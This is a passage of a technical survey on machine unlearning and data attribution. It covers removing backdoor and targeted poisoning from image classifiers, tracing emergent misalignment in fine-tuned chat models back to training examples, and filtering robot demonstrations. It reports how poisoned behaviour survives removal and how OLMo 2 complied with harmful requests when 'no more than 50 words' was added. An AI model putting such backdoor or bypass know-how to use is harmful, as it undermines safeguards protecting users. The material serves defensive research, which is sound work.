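| Fine-tuning | 86.7% | 89.4% | 2.9% |
| Fine-tuning last layers | 63.8% | 89.4% | 3.0% |
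| Retraining last layers | 43.3% | 87.9% | 2.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 10.0% | 86.1% | 2.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 10.0% | 71.9% | 1.6% |

Fine-tuning recovered about 87% of the accuracy lost to indiscriminate poison but left almost all of the planted noise detectable. Gradient ascent removed much more of the noise's trace but ruined the classifier. Fine-tuning with added noise did better, with 1.6% flagged and 86.5% accuracy, but on the film reviews it lowered GPT-2's accuracy by several points and left much of the trace. SCRUB brought accuracy back to 84.2% after indiscriminate poison, although the paper's text describes it as failing completely in that case.

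No method removed the targeted or backdoor poison either. Gradient ascent weakened the targeted poison in the image network but lowered accuracy by well over 10 points. Ordinary fine-tuning kept accuracy high but did little or nothing to reduce the misclassifications. The targeted results rest on a limited sample, because removal can be tested only where the attack worked, and it had worked on only about 29% of the 100 images that Pawelczyk and colleagues chose as targets.

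Most of the methods looked successful on a standard membership-inference test, but that test had barely detected the forget set before removal, so a low score afterwards was no evidence that they had worked.

### Two explanations for the failure

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest first that poison moves the weights further than ordinary examples do, so a method that uses little compute cannot move them all the way back. They tested this with a logistic regression on features from an image network, where they could measure the distance exactly. Removing 384 poisoned examples moved the weights much further than removing 384 random clean ones.

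Their second explanation is that poison moves the weights in directions that clean data hardly affects. They built a linear regression with 1,000 input features, of which only the first 50 varied much. They then compared removing 1,000 poisoned examples with removing 3,200 clean ones, numbers chosen so that both removals required a weight change of about the same size. For the poison, the gradients on the remaining clean data were nearly at right angles to the change needed. Further training on clean data would therefore make little progress towards removing the poison's effect, as in the two-weight model of the image-classifier case, where the remaining example never moves b.

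This explains why fine-tuning can leave poison in place, but not why gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB also fail, since all three use the poisoned examples. It also fits one of the image results poorly. The regression test used indiscriminate poison, but in the deep network, fine-tuning recovered most of the accuracy lost to that kind of poison. Perhaps a network can become accurate again without returning to the weights that retraining would give.

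If the second explanation is right, an influence-function update should have an advantage, because it multiplies the gradients of the poisoned examples by the inverse Hessian. In the artificial regression, the loss curves about 10,000 times less along the 950 quiet features than along the first 50, and the inverse Hessian would compensate for this difference. But damping would weaken this effect in a deep network.

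### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies' results are compatible where they overlap, although their titles suggest a disagreement. Both tested fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 after poisoning that lowers general accuracy, and both found that fine-tuning restored most but not all of the accuracy. Warnecke and colleagues also say that no method completely removed the effect of the wrong labels.

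The studies reach different conclusions because they define removal differently. Warnecke and colleagues require only that the network classify new images correctly. A backdoor or targeted attack can remain after general accuracy has recovered, because it affects few or no ordinary test images. The planted noise is a stricter test still, since it can show that a network depends on the forget set even when no behaviour has changed. That dependence may not matter to an engineer repairing a faulty classifier, but it counts as a failure of untraining.

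Warnecke and colleagues also had an easier task in one respect, because they knew the right label for every poisoned image and trained the network towards it. Pawelczyk and colleagues' methods could only discard the poisoned examples. Warnecke and colleagues' wrong labels were also simple swaps, whereas Pawelczyk and colleagues optimised some of their poison to have as much effect as possible.

Neither study shows whether an influence-function update can remove a backdoor or a targeted attack from a deep network. Pawelczyk and colleagues mention a 2023 study of networks that learn from graphs, in which such updates reduced the effect of maliciously added connections. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark, tested other methods on CIFAR-10 with flipped labels and backdoors, again with all the poisoned examples identified. Its results also varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method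 kept its accuracy when removing 2,500 flipped labels but not 5,000.

### When only part of the poison is known

In practice, a developer is unlikely to find every poisoned example. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) varied the share of poisoned examples that the developer has found from 10% to 100%. They used two kinds of bad data. One was a backdoor, in which a small white pattern makes the network answer with a fixed class. The other was confusion between two classes, such as cats and dogs, where half of the images in each class carry the other's label. In most tests they altered 1% of the training data, though confusion on CIFAR-10 needed 10% to have a clear effect.

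Even after 80% of the bad data was deleted, retraining from scratch did not remove the effect. The CIFAR-10 backdoor used 500 poisoned images (1% of the training set), so deleting 80% of them leaves 100 (0.2%). Goel and colleagues saw similar results when they poisoned only 0.2% of the data, which suggests that the 100 remaining images can be enough to implant the backdoor again.

If the list of bad data is incomplete, the usual reference, a network retrained without the listed data, still has the fault the developer wants to remove. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point. Goel and colleagues instead compare methods against a network retrained without any of the bad data, which a researcher can train but a developer with an incomplete list cannot. They are therefore testing behaviour unlearning rather than untraining.

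SSD could remove the backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified, or 50 images on CIFAR-10. It estimates each weight's importance for the forget set and for the training data more generally, using the diagonal of the Fisher information. If a weight is much more important for the forget set, SSD multiplies it by

min(λ × general importance / importance for the forget set, 1)

where λ sets how strongly to shrink it. Every poisoned image contains the same pattern, so the 50 known images probably point to the weights that respond to the other 450 as well. SSD also does no further training on the retain set, which still contains those 450.

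SSD failed completely on the confused classes. A cat labelled "dog" looks like any other cat, so there may be no separate group of weights to shrink. Even on the backdoor, SSD noticeably lowered the network's general accuracy. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) made it less sensitive to outliers and report that this cut the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%. But Pawelczyk and colleagues found that SSD failed to remove their planted noise, even with the complete list and many settings. They attribute the difference to their more adversarial forms of poison. The noise also differs for every image, so there is no shared pattern for SSD to find.

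### Finding the rest of the poison

When only some of the poisoned training examples are known, another approach is to find the rest. Goel and colleagues warn that this may be impossible when the known sample is small and the alterations are hard to see. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) attempts it with even less information, starting from a single test image that the poisoned network gets wrong.

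Li and colleagues found that ranking the training images by their influence on that wrong answer, calculated with EK-FAC, identified only a few poisoned images and flagged many clean ones. They therefore measure how the influence scores change. They slightly blur, rotate or recolour the test image, give it a random label, and recalculate every training image's influence. The poisoned images' scores fall because those images supported the original wrong answer, while the scores of clean images mostly change little or in no consistent direction. They repeat this with several alterations and flag a training image if its score falls sharply in nearly all of them.

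Li and colleagues tested this on datasets including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. In most of the tests on these two, they poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images or 125 CIFAR-100 images. They used three kinds of attack, including the backdoor Goel and colleagues studied and a targeted attack of the kind Pawelczyk and colleagues could not remove. They report better results than five other detection methods in every setting.

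Removal still relies largely on retraining, one of the five removal methods combined with the search. SCRUB and SSD worked when the list of flagged images was reasonably accurate, but the network lost much of its accuracy when the list included many clean images. Retraining from scratch and fine-tuning on the remaining data were much less affected by these mistakes and gave the best results.

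## A chat model turned harmful by fine-tuning: finding the examples responsible

Fine-tuning a chat model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it harmful on subjects those answers don't cover, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give harmful answers to general questions as well.

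Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on any set of wrong answers made the model broadly harmful, more so than fine-tuning on the insecure code did. Correct answers to the same questions had no comparable effect.

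In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on wrong career advice, then asked it 44 questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world and how to put out a pan of burning oil. A second model rated each answer from 0 to 9 for agreement with human values, and they counted answers rated below 3 as misaligned. Over 95% of the original model's answers passed as aligned, but about 45% were misaligned after fine-tuning.

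A developer who sees such answers may not know which data caused them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes several quick ways to realign a model like this, but they leave the bad examples in the dataset for the next training run. The developer can instead find the examples responsible, delete them and fine-tune the original model again, which removes exactly what those examples contributed during fine-tuning.

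### Turning a behaviour into a target

An attribution score needs a target φ, a differentiable function of the weights that rises as the model shows more of the behaviour. The share of harmful answers doesn't work directly, because a judge reads finished text, and small changes to the weights usually leave that text the same.

The probability of an answer does change smoothly with the weights. The simplest target is therefore the log-probability of a harmful answer that the model has given:

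φ = log p(answer | question)

The gradient for a harmful answer shows how to change the weights to make that answer more probable. But much of that gradient may reflect features unrelated to harm, such as being in English or giving advice. Training examples that share those features would then get high scores too.

Paulo and colleagues deal with this by contrasting answers. They sample ten answers to each question, have the judge score them, and give each answer a weight:

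φ = sum of w × log p(answer | question)

w = (average score for that question) − (score of this answer)

If a question had three answers scored 8, 8 and 2, the average would be 6 and the weights would be −2, −2 and 4. The target rises when the harmful answer becomes more probable and the two good ones become less probable. Since the weights sum to zero, features that all three answers share largely cancel out. The judge only supplies the weights, so the method doesn't need a gradient of the judge's scores.

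Another kind of target uses the model's activations, the lists of numbers with which each layer represents the text. Some traits correspond roughly to a direction in these numbers. To find a direction for "evil", researchers record the activations when an instruction tells the model to be evil and when it tells the model to be kind, then subtract one from the other. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use a direction v of this kind as their target:

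φ = ⟨v, activations on a test answer⟩

They test on the fine-tuned model's answers that the judge rated most evil. They argue that a score based on the probability of a particular answer depends too much on its wording. In one test, the model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, with remarks about identity checks, privacy and speech laws. The training data with the most influence on the answer's probability concerned topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food. When they used the "evil" direction as the target instead, the most influential data concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

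A direction found with one dataset may be the wrong one to remove from a model fine-tuned on another. Li, Dai and colleagues extracted "misalignment" directions from models fine-tuned on different bad datasets. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar (average cosine similarity 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own direction from its activations lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%.

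They also found that the models fine-tuned on bad data were most harmful on questions that resembled that data in the original model's activations. Models that were only told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. A direction built from evil and kind instructions may therefore capture something other than what the fine-tuning changed, so only retraining can show whether that direction was a good target.

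### Scoring, deleting and training again

Once φ has a gradient, the influence formula from the linear case gives the score. Deleting an example with loss gradient g moves the weights by about H⁻¹g, which changes φ by about ∇φᵀH⁻¹g, where ∇φ is the gradient of φ. The attribution score reverses the sign:

score = −∇φᵀH⁻¹g

A positive score means that deleting the example should lower φ, so the example supports the behaviour. Both *Concept Influence* and *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* use EK-FAC to approximate the inverse Hessian and fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

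Paulo and colleagues also tried a score that needs less compute, the cosine similarity between the example's gradient and the target's. This score is similar to TracIn, which sums the inner products of the two gradients over training steps, but it uses only the finished model and ignores the gradients' lengths. Filtering with it worked almost as well as filtering with EK-FAC.

The researchers then rank the training examples by score, delete a share of the highest-ranked ones, fine-tune the original model on the rest, and repeat the test questions. Only the order of the scores matters, and influence estimates got the order mostly right in Koh and colleagues' tests on linear models.

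Kowal and colleagues also derive scores that need no gradients with respect to the weights. They first replace the Hessian with the identity matrix. The score is then a product of v, a matrix that depends on both the training example and the test answer, and the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. They replace this matrix with the identity too, and stand in for the remaining gradient with a difference in activations:

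projection difference = ⟨v, activations on the training answer − activations on the model's own answer⟩

The "own answer" is what the model would have said to the same prompt before fine-tuning. A still simpler score, the vector filter, leaves it out:

vector filter = ⟨v, activations on the training answer⟩

Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 seconds with the projection difference and about 1,170 seconds with either gradient-based score, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. However, the vector filter gives a high score to any training answer that looks evil, even if the model would already have given a similar one and has little to learn from it. The derivation is also rough, because it discards the matrix that links a particular training example to a particular test answer.

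### Mixtures of good and bad data

Kowal and colleagues tested these scores on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using four datasets that covered political opinions, medical advice, code and school mathematics. Half of the answers in each dataset were harmless and half were bad, for example biased, dangerous, insecure or wrong. A judge then rated the fine-tuned models from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy.

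Deleting the highest-scored examples substantially lowered the model's "evil" score. For Qwen, Concept Influence did this better than classical influence functions on all four datasets. The scores that take less compute were competitive when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. On the mathematics data, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to identify the bad examples, because a wrong sum doesn't look evil and its activations therefore do little to indicate how training on it will affect the model.

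Training on only the top-scored 10% to 20% of examples could make a model much more evil than training on the full mixture. For insecure code, the "evil" score rose from about 1 to about 10, according to a summary of *Concept Influence* by the research organisation FAR.AI. Part of this increase is unsurprising because half of the full mixture is harmless, and a good ranking would leave most of that half out of the top fifth. Paulo and colleagues also found that when all the data was bad, training on a random 5% could do slightly more harm than training on the whole set. So getting a more harmful model from less data doesn't prove that the selected examples were unusually harmful.

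Kowal and colleagues also tried the method on real data, more than 10,000 conversation trees written by volunteers, with 2% to 3% toxic content. Training Qwen2-7B on all of the English part raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction score and an "evil" score of 0.8. This is a good result for the method that needs the least compute. However, all these "evil" scores are very low on a 100-point scale, and the instruction test may miss other skills that the remaining 95% of the data would have taught.

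### When every example is bad

If the training data mixed good and bad answers, a text classifier could pick out many of the bad ones. Paulo and colleagues set a harder test by using only bad advice, about cars, careers or education, with 5,900 training examples for each subject. They compared influence scores with WildGuard, a classifier built to recognise harmful requests and answers. WildGuard marked all the training examples as unsafe, so they ranked the examples by its confidence score.

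Each result is an average over 12 fine-tuning runs with different starting values and data orders. The table shows the approximate effect of removing 20% of the career advice.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | 45% |
| Most influential | 40% |
| Least influential | 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

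The influence scores clearly contain information that the classifier's ratings lack, but deleting examples by influence was a poor way to remove the behaviour. Deleting the most influential fifth of the training examples removed only about a ninth of the misaligned answers, because the other 80% were also bad advice and were enough to produce the behaviour. Goel and colleagues had the same problem with an image backdoor, which survived retraining after they deleted 80% of the poisoned examples.

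The differences were clearer when Paulo and colleagues selected examples to keep. Training on 5% of the data produced about 20% to 60% misaligned answers, depending on which 5% they chose. They also sorted the career advice into ten equal groups by influence and trained a model on each. The most influential group produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential group produced one about 20 points below it. Rates for the groups in between mostly fell in order, so the scores are informative across the whole ranking, not just at its ends.

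Training on only the most influential 1% of examples (about 59), repeated to match the usual number of training steps, reproduced most of the misalignment. The least influential 1% caused almost none. Some of the difference comes from how well the model learns the bad advice itself, since training on the least influential fifth also lowered the rate of bad answers on the original subject from about 95% to just under 80%.

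The most and least influential examples look different, at least for career advice. One of the most influential answers tells a would-be programmer to learn outdated languages or get a certificate in typewriting. Another tells someone with a gap in their work history to claim they were an undercover agent. The least influential answers are often just unhelpful, such as one that recommends a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience.

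But Paulo and colleagues found no simple rule that explained the difference. A language model rated the examples for wrongness, overconfidence and several other qualities. The wrongness and overconfidence ratings correlated only moderately with influence, and filtering by the ratings worked less well than filtering by influence. An example's length and the model's loss on it were of little use. Wang and colleagues had also found that subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so wrongness alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

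The misalignment an example causes depends on its form as well as its content. Li, Dai and colleagues compared the same bad examples written as advice and as code, and the code version caused about half as much misalignment on average. A classifier that detects only harmful content would miss this difference.

### Different models, different examples

Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families. All became misaligned, and in each model, removing the most influential fifth of the examples gave a lower rate of misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. But the most influential examples differed between models.

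For car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. For careers and education, some pairs of models had negative correlations. Random variation in training explains only a little of this disagreement, because scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama and retrained the model, the filtering usually still worked, but less well than with OLMo's own scores. Scores from models in the same family didn't clearly agree more than scores from models in different families. An example's influence therefore depends partly on the model trained on it, so a list of the worst examples for one model is only a rough guide for another. A developer who switches to a new base model would need to compute the scores again.

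### A fault in a production dataset

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a fault that nobody had introduced on purpose, whereas the datasets above were built to cause misalignment. They examined OLMo 2 7B, whose developers publish its training data and intermediate checkpoints. The developers fine-tuned the model on example answers and then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one. They had collected 378,341 pairs by sampling answers from 20 language models and having GPT-4o grade them.

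Xiao and Aranguri looked for unexpected changes by comparing how the model's answers changed during DPO with the difference between the two answers in each training pair. They grouped the results by similarity. Some groups showed harmless changes, such as more bold text and longer replies to greetings. One group contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and answered after it.

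A harmless formatting instruction often triggered the change. The model usually refused when a harmful request came alone, but sometimes complied if the user added "no more than 50 words". On 120 such prompts, with 100 answers to each, it gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time, up from close to zero before DPO.

To find the cause, they took 150 prompts that produced this behaviour. For each prompt, they ran a harmful answer and a refusal through the pre-DPO model and subtracted the refusal's activations from the harmful answer's. They averaged these differences to get a target direction. For each training pair, they then subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the accepted answer's, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the target direction. The top-ranked pairs were mostly harmful requests where the accepted answer complied and the rejected one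 refused, so the grading had favoured the wrong answer.

They compared this ranking with LESS, a gradient-based score, and with a language model that rated how toxic each answer was. After removing the top-ranked pairs, they repeated the whole DPO stage. The table shows the rate of harmful answers after removing three different numbers of pairs, and the cost of ranking the full dataset.

| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | Cost |
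|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | – |
| LESS | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | $320 |
| Toxicity rating | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | $500 |
| Activation direction | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | $30 |

All three rankings beat random removal at every size. Using the activation direction to remove 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the dataset, lowered the harmful rate by 63%. It is less certain which ranking is best. The reported margins of error cover the choice of test prompts but not the random differences between training runs. The three random removals differ by 1.5 percentage points, more than the gap between the activation direction and the toxicity rating in the last column.

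The low compute figure for the activation direction also excludes the search for suitable prompts. Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 candidate prompts and sampled 400 answers to each, or 3.2 million in total, to find the 150 they used. LESS used the same prompts, but the toxicity rating didn't require them.

Filtering did little damage to useful skills. After 30,000 pairs were removed using the activation direction, the model solved 72.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 72.5% before, and followed instructions about as well. It refused slightly more harmless requests (9.2%, up from 6.8%), but removing pairs at random had nearly the same effect.

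They also tried keeping the 30,000 pairs but swapping the accepted and rejected answers. This lowered the harmful rate further, to 1.66%, a fall of 78%. But mathematics accuracy fell to 68.2%, and the model refused 11.2% of harmless requests. Swapping the answers in 30,000 random pairs did almost the same damage and lowered the harmful rate too, to 4.96%. So part of the improvement seems to come from swapping answers in any pairs rather than from finding the right ones, perhaps because swapping makes the model refuse more often in general.

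The largest improvement came from removing every pair that involved any of four language models whose answers were overrepresented near the top of a ranking. One version of this filter lowered the harmful rate to 1.17% without hurting performance in mathematics. However, it removed at least a quarter of the dataset, and Xiao and Aranguri don't report what happens when four other models' answers are removed instead. The result still suggests a practical check, because a developer can easily look up which model wrote each answer.

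### Whether the removed examples caused the behaviour

The harmful rate might fall after filtering even if the removed examples weren't responsible, because less data means less training, which could weaken any behaviour. Paulo and colleagues checked this by repeating some of the remaining examples to restore the usual number of training steps, and their results hardly changed. Removing examples at random is a simpler check, and it matters most when a large share of the data is deleted.

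In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee show how much effect removing examples at random can have. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, trained OLMo 3 7B on the mixture, and removed half of it in various ways.

| Method | Bad examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.72% |
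| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation change | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The "activation change" method compares how fine-tuning shifts the activations on each training example with how it shifts them on test questions. The probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations of made-up good and bad answers. Removing examples at random achieved most of the one-third cut in misalignment that EK-FAC seems to have produced when compared only with no removal.

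Using a language model to read the examples and pick out the bad ones removed the behaviour completely, so influence scores are unnecessary when bad examples are this easy to recognise. The table also supports the claim that some bad examples matter more than others. The activation method removed fewer bad examples than EK-FAC but left about half as many misaligned answers.

Paulo and colleagues obtained a better result for EK-FAC. They also tested an equal mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly and EK-FAC did so less well, but filtering with EK-FAC gave slightly lower rates of misalignment. Their target may explain the difference, since its weights cancel out what good and bad answers share. How well a ranking identifies bad examples is an imperfect guide to how well filtering with it removes the behaviour.

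The behaviour may also disappear because training went wrong. In another of Rosser and Lee's tests, filtering with a probe seemed to stop the model from mentioning ethical frameworks, but that training run had largely failed to turn the model into an assistant. The model behaved like the untrained version on everything else too. A test of ordinary skills would catch this failure.

Adding the examples back is a stronger test of whether they cause the behaviour. Rosser and Lee trained a model only on programming problems, and it refused harmful requests no more often than before. When they added the documents that their judge or probe had linked most strongly to refusal, the refusals returned. The removal and addition results agree, which is good evidence that those documents teach the model to refuse.

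### Behaviours that no filter removed

Rosser and Lee studied seven behaviours that OLMo 3 7B picks up when it learns to be an assistant, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They trained on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the real dataset, and removed the 10% or 25% of documents that each method ranked highest. For most of the behaviours, no method clearly beat random removal, though refusal was an exception.

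Surprisingly, removing 10% of the dataset did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often, even though only about 0.2% of the documents contained wording like this. Deleting every bold marker from the training data also did not reduce the model's use of bold text.

Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned many of these habits, because its earlier training included assistant-style text. Fine-tuning may only make it act as an assistant more consistently, which brings out the habits it learned with that role. Their evidence is that training on programming problems alone produced most of the behaviours, though some appeared less strongly. They tested only small-scale fine-tuning and call the explanation a hypothesis. Alternatively, every document may contribute a little, so that no small group of them is responsible.

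If either explanation is right, a better attribution score would not help, because no small set of examples is responsible for the behaviour. Before ranking examples, a developer can check for this by fine-tuning the model on data with no obvious connection to the behaviour. If the behaviour appears anyway, deleting selected examples is unlikely to remove it.

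## A robot trained by imitation: which demonstrations to remove

Engineers often teach a robot by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, and a recording, called a demonstration, pairs what the robot observed at each moment with the action the person chose. Behaviour cloning then trains a policy to predict the action from the observation. The training set is fixed, as in the earlier cases, but success now means completing the whole task, which depends on a long series of actions.

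*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses influence functions to rank demonstrations by their effect on that outcome. It then removes the lowest-ranked ones and retrains the policy, without editing the old policy's weights. The experiments therefore test whether the ranking picks the right demonstrations to remove.

### Why an easily predicted demonstration can do harm

The training loss measures the robot's errors only in the recorded situations. When the robot acts on its own, a small mistake may put it in a position that no demonstration covers, and the training loss does not measure how well it acts there.

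A demonstration can also teach a strategy that works in the recording and fails later. In TuckBox, one of Agia and colleagues' tasks, a robot tucks a recycling bin under a shelf. In 80 of the 120 demonstrations it slides the bin into place, and in the other 40 it first picks the bin up and moves it. Every demonstration succeeds, and the sliding ones are smoother. Before testing, the researchers changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The loss on the sliding demonstrations stayed the same because the recordings had not changed.

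Influence scores have the same weakness if their target is prediction error. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) estimates each demonstration's influence on the validation loss, the error on recordings kept out of training. If most of those recordings also showed sliding, the sliding demonstrations would look useful.

### From the result of a run to a score

CUPID starts with rollouts, which are recorded runs of the trained policy. A rollout τ has return R(τ) = +1 if the robot succeeds and −1 if it fails. The expected return J is the average of R(τ) over the rollouts that the policy could produce, weighted by their probabilities p(τ). Since the gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p,

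∇J = average over rollouts of R(τ) ∇log p(τ)

The probability of a rollout is a product of three kinds of factor: the probability of the starting state, of each action the policy takes, and of each state that follows. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the action terms depend on the policy's weights. The physics of the task therefore drops out:

∇J = average over rollouts of R(τ) × (sum over steps of ∇log π(a|s))

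Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. By the influence formula from the linear case, giving a demonstration with loss gradient g slightly more weight moves the policy's weights in the direction −H⁻¹g. Combining the two gives

score = average over rollouts of R(τ) × (sum over steps of −∇log π(a|s)ᵀH⁻¹g)

Each term in the sum estimates how much the demonstration raises the log-probability of one action the robot took. This counts in the demonstration's favour if the run succeeded and against it if the run failed. The score is the attribution score from the chat-model case, with expected return as the target.

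To see how the signs combine, suppose that a policy with one weight, θ, makes a single choice. It lifts a box with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) and otherwise pushes it. In testing, lifting always succeeds and pushing always fails. Demonstration A shows a lift and demonstration B shows a push. Training on both gives θ = 0, so each action has probability 0.5. The loss is 0.69 on each demonstration, so prediction error does not distinguish them.

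At θ = 0, the log-probability of lifting has gradient 0.5, the loss on A has gradient −0.5, and the Hessian of the average loss is 0.25. The effect of A on lifting is therefore −0.5 × (−0.5)/0.25 = +1. The same calculation gives the other effects.

| Invented rollout | Return | Effect of A | Effect of B | Return × A | Return × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts and succeeds | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
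| Pushes and fails | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Average (the score) | | | | +1 | −1 |

The failed run also raises A's score, because A makes the failing action less probable. Dividing B's score by the number of demonstrations and reversing the sign gives the predicted effect of deleting B, which is a 0.5 increase in expected return. Retraining on A alone gives a policy that always lifts, which raises the return from 0 to 1. The influence estimate is again too small, but it ranks the demonstrations correctly, and CUPID needs only the ranking.

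### Approximations for a real policy

Agia and colleagues mostly use diffusion policies, which start from a random action and remove the noise in many steps. The log-probability of the final action is hard to compute. Substituting the negative training loss worked poorly, because the highest-scoring demonstrations rarely resembled what the robot had done. Agia and colleagues instead replaced both the log-probability and the training loss with the squared length of the noise that the network predicts, which had given better estimates for image generators. They also replaced the Hessian with a Gauss-Newton matrix and compressed each gradient to 4,000 numbers by random projection. Scoring a whole dataset still takes about as much computation as training the policy.

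### Simulated tasks

The simulated tests used three tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark, which are, from easiest to hardest, Lift, Square and Transport. Each has 300 demonstrations by people of varying skill. Agia and colleagues trained a policy on about two-thirds of them, scored the demonstrations with 100 rollouts, removed between 10% and 90% of those demonstrations, and retrained. They averaged the results over three random seeds.

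The benefit of filtering depended on the task. On Lift, the policy already succeeded every time, and about 15% of the data was enough to reach that level. On Transport, which needs two arms, filtering clearly improved the policy. On Square, removing almost any demonstrations made the policy worse.

DemInf, which favours diverse and predictable demonstrations, kept the ones with the best human quality ratings, but policies trained on CUPID's choices did as well or better. Even filtering by the human ratings themselves lowered success on two of the three tasks. The best results came from CUPID-Quality, which averages the CUPID ranking with a measure that penalises demonstrations with erratic influence values.

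Ranking the demonstrations took fewer rollouts than estimating each score accurately would. The ranking stopped changing much after 25 to 50 rollouts on the two easier tasks and 50 to 100 on Transport.

### Real-robot tasks

On a real robot arm, Agia and colleagues used 25 rollouts for scoring and another 25 attempts to test each retrained policy. Besides TuckBox, they tested two tasks:

- In Figure-8, the robot ties a rope in a simple hitch. The 160 demonstrations are divided equally among four levels of quality.
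- In Bookshelf, the robot pulls out a book, horizontally if nothing lies on top of it and vertically if another book does. Most of the demonstrations with a white background show a horizontal pull, so the policy often pulled horizontally whenever it saw white, and the upper book fell.

The table gives the success rates Agia and colleagues report after removing 66% of the demonstrations for the first two tasks and 50% for Bookshelf. Demo-SCORE trains a classifier to tell successful rollouts from failed ones and keeps demonstrations that resemble the successes. For the last row, the researchers chose demonstrations using their own knowledge of which were good.

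| Filtering method | Figure-8 | TuckBox | Bookshelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0% | 44% |
| Random | 32% | 44% | 48% |
| Demo-SCORE | 56% | – | 44% |
| DemInf | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| CUPID-Quality | 80% | 4% | 20% |
| CUPID | 72% | 84% | 84% |
| Researchers' labels | 84% | 88% | 96% |

CUPID beat random removal by at least 36 percentage points on every task, too large a gap to attribute to chance with 25 attempts. On Figure-8, it succeeded only two more times than DemInf. The quality measures helped on the rope task, where clumsy demonstrations were the problem, but did badly on the other tasks. For TuckBox, 97% of the demonstrations DemInf kept were sliding ones, and CUPID-Quality lowered success on Bookshelf to less than half its original rate.

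The TuckBox result is hard to explain. Pick-and-place demonstrations made up 33% of the data before CUPID's filtering and only 42% after it, yet success rose from 0% to 84%. Random removal also raised success, to 44%, even though it should leave the proportion near 33%. The policy may be sensitive to which few dozen demonstrations remain, and the researchers did not average the real-robot results over several seeds as they did in simulation.

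The derivation doesn't explain the result either. The original TuckBox policy failed every time, so J was already at its minimum of −1, where its gradient is zero. An exact calculation would therefore give every demonstration a score of zero. CUPID's scores were informative probably because it uses a substitute for the log-probability. With every return equal to −1, the method in effect removes the demonstrations whose gradients most resemble those of the failed runs. This rule is reasonable when the data also contains a strategy that works, but it doesn't estimate influence on expected return.

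### Demonstrations that duplicate each other

CUPID scores each demonstration separately, so it may keep several that teach the same thing, a limitation that Agia and colleagues acknowledge. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping the influence of each demonstration on each rollout instead of only the total, since two demonstrations with the same total can support different successful rollouts. It picks demonstrations one at a time, favouring those that have a high total and support rollouts that the earlier picks do not.

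With half of the Square demonstrations removed, TUCO's success rate was 14.2 percentage points higher than CUPID's, and also higher than the rate with the full data. Much of the harm that Agia and colleagues saw on this task may therefore have come from poor combinations of demonstrations rather than from the loss of data. TUCO's advantage averaged only 2.1 points in another test, where the demonstrations came from one simulator and the policy ran in a different one.

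Zhu and colleagues also independently tested CUPID on real robots, although they used it to choose data to add rather than remove. They had ten real demonstrations per task and 1,200 simulated ones, and each method chose 600 of the simulated ones. They trained every policy from scratch and tested it 40 times per task.

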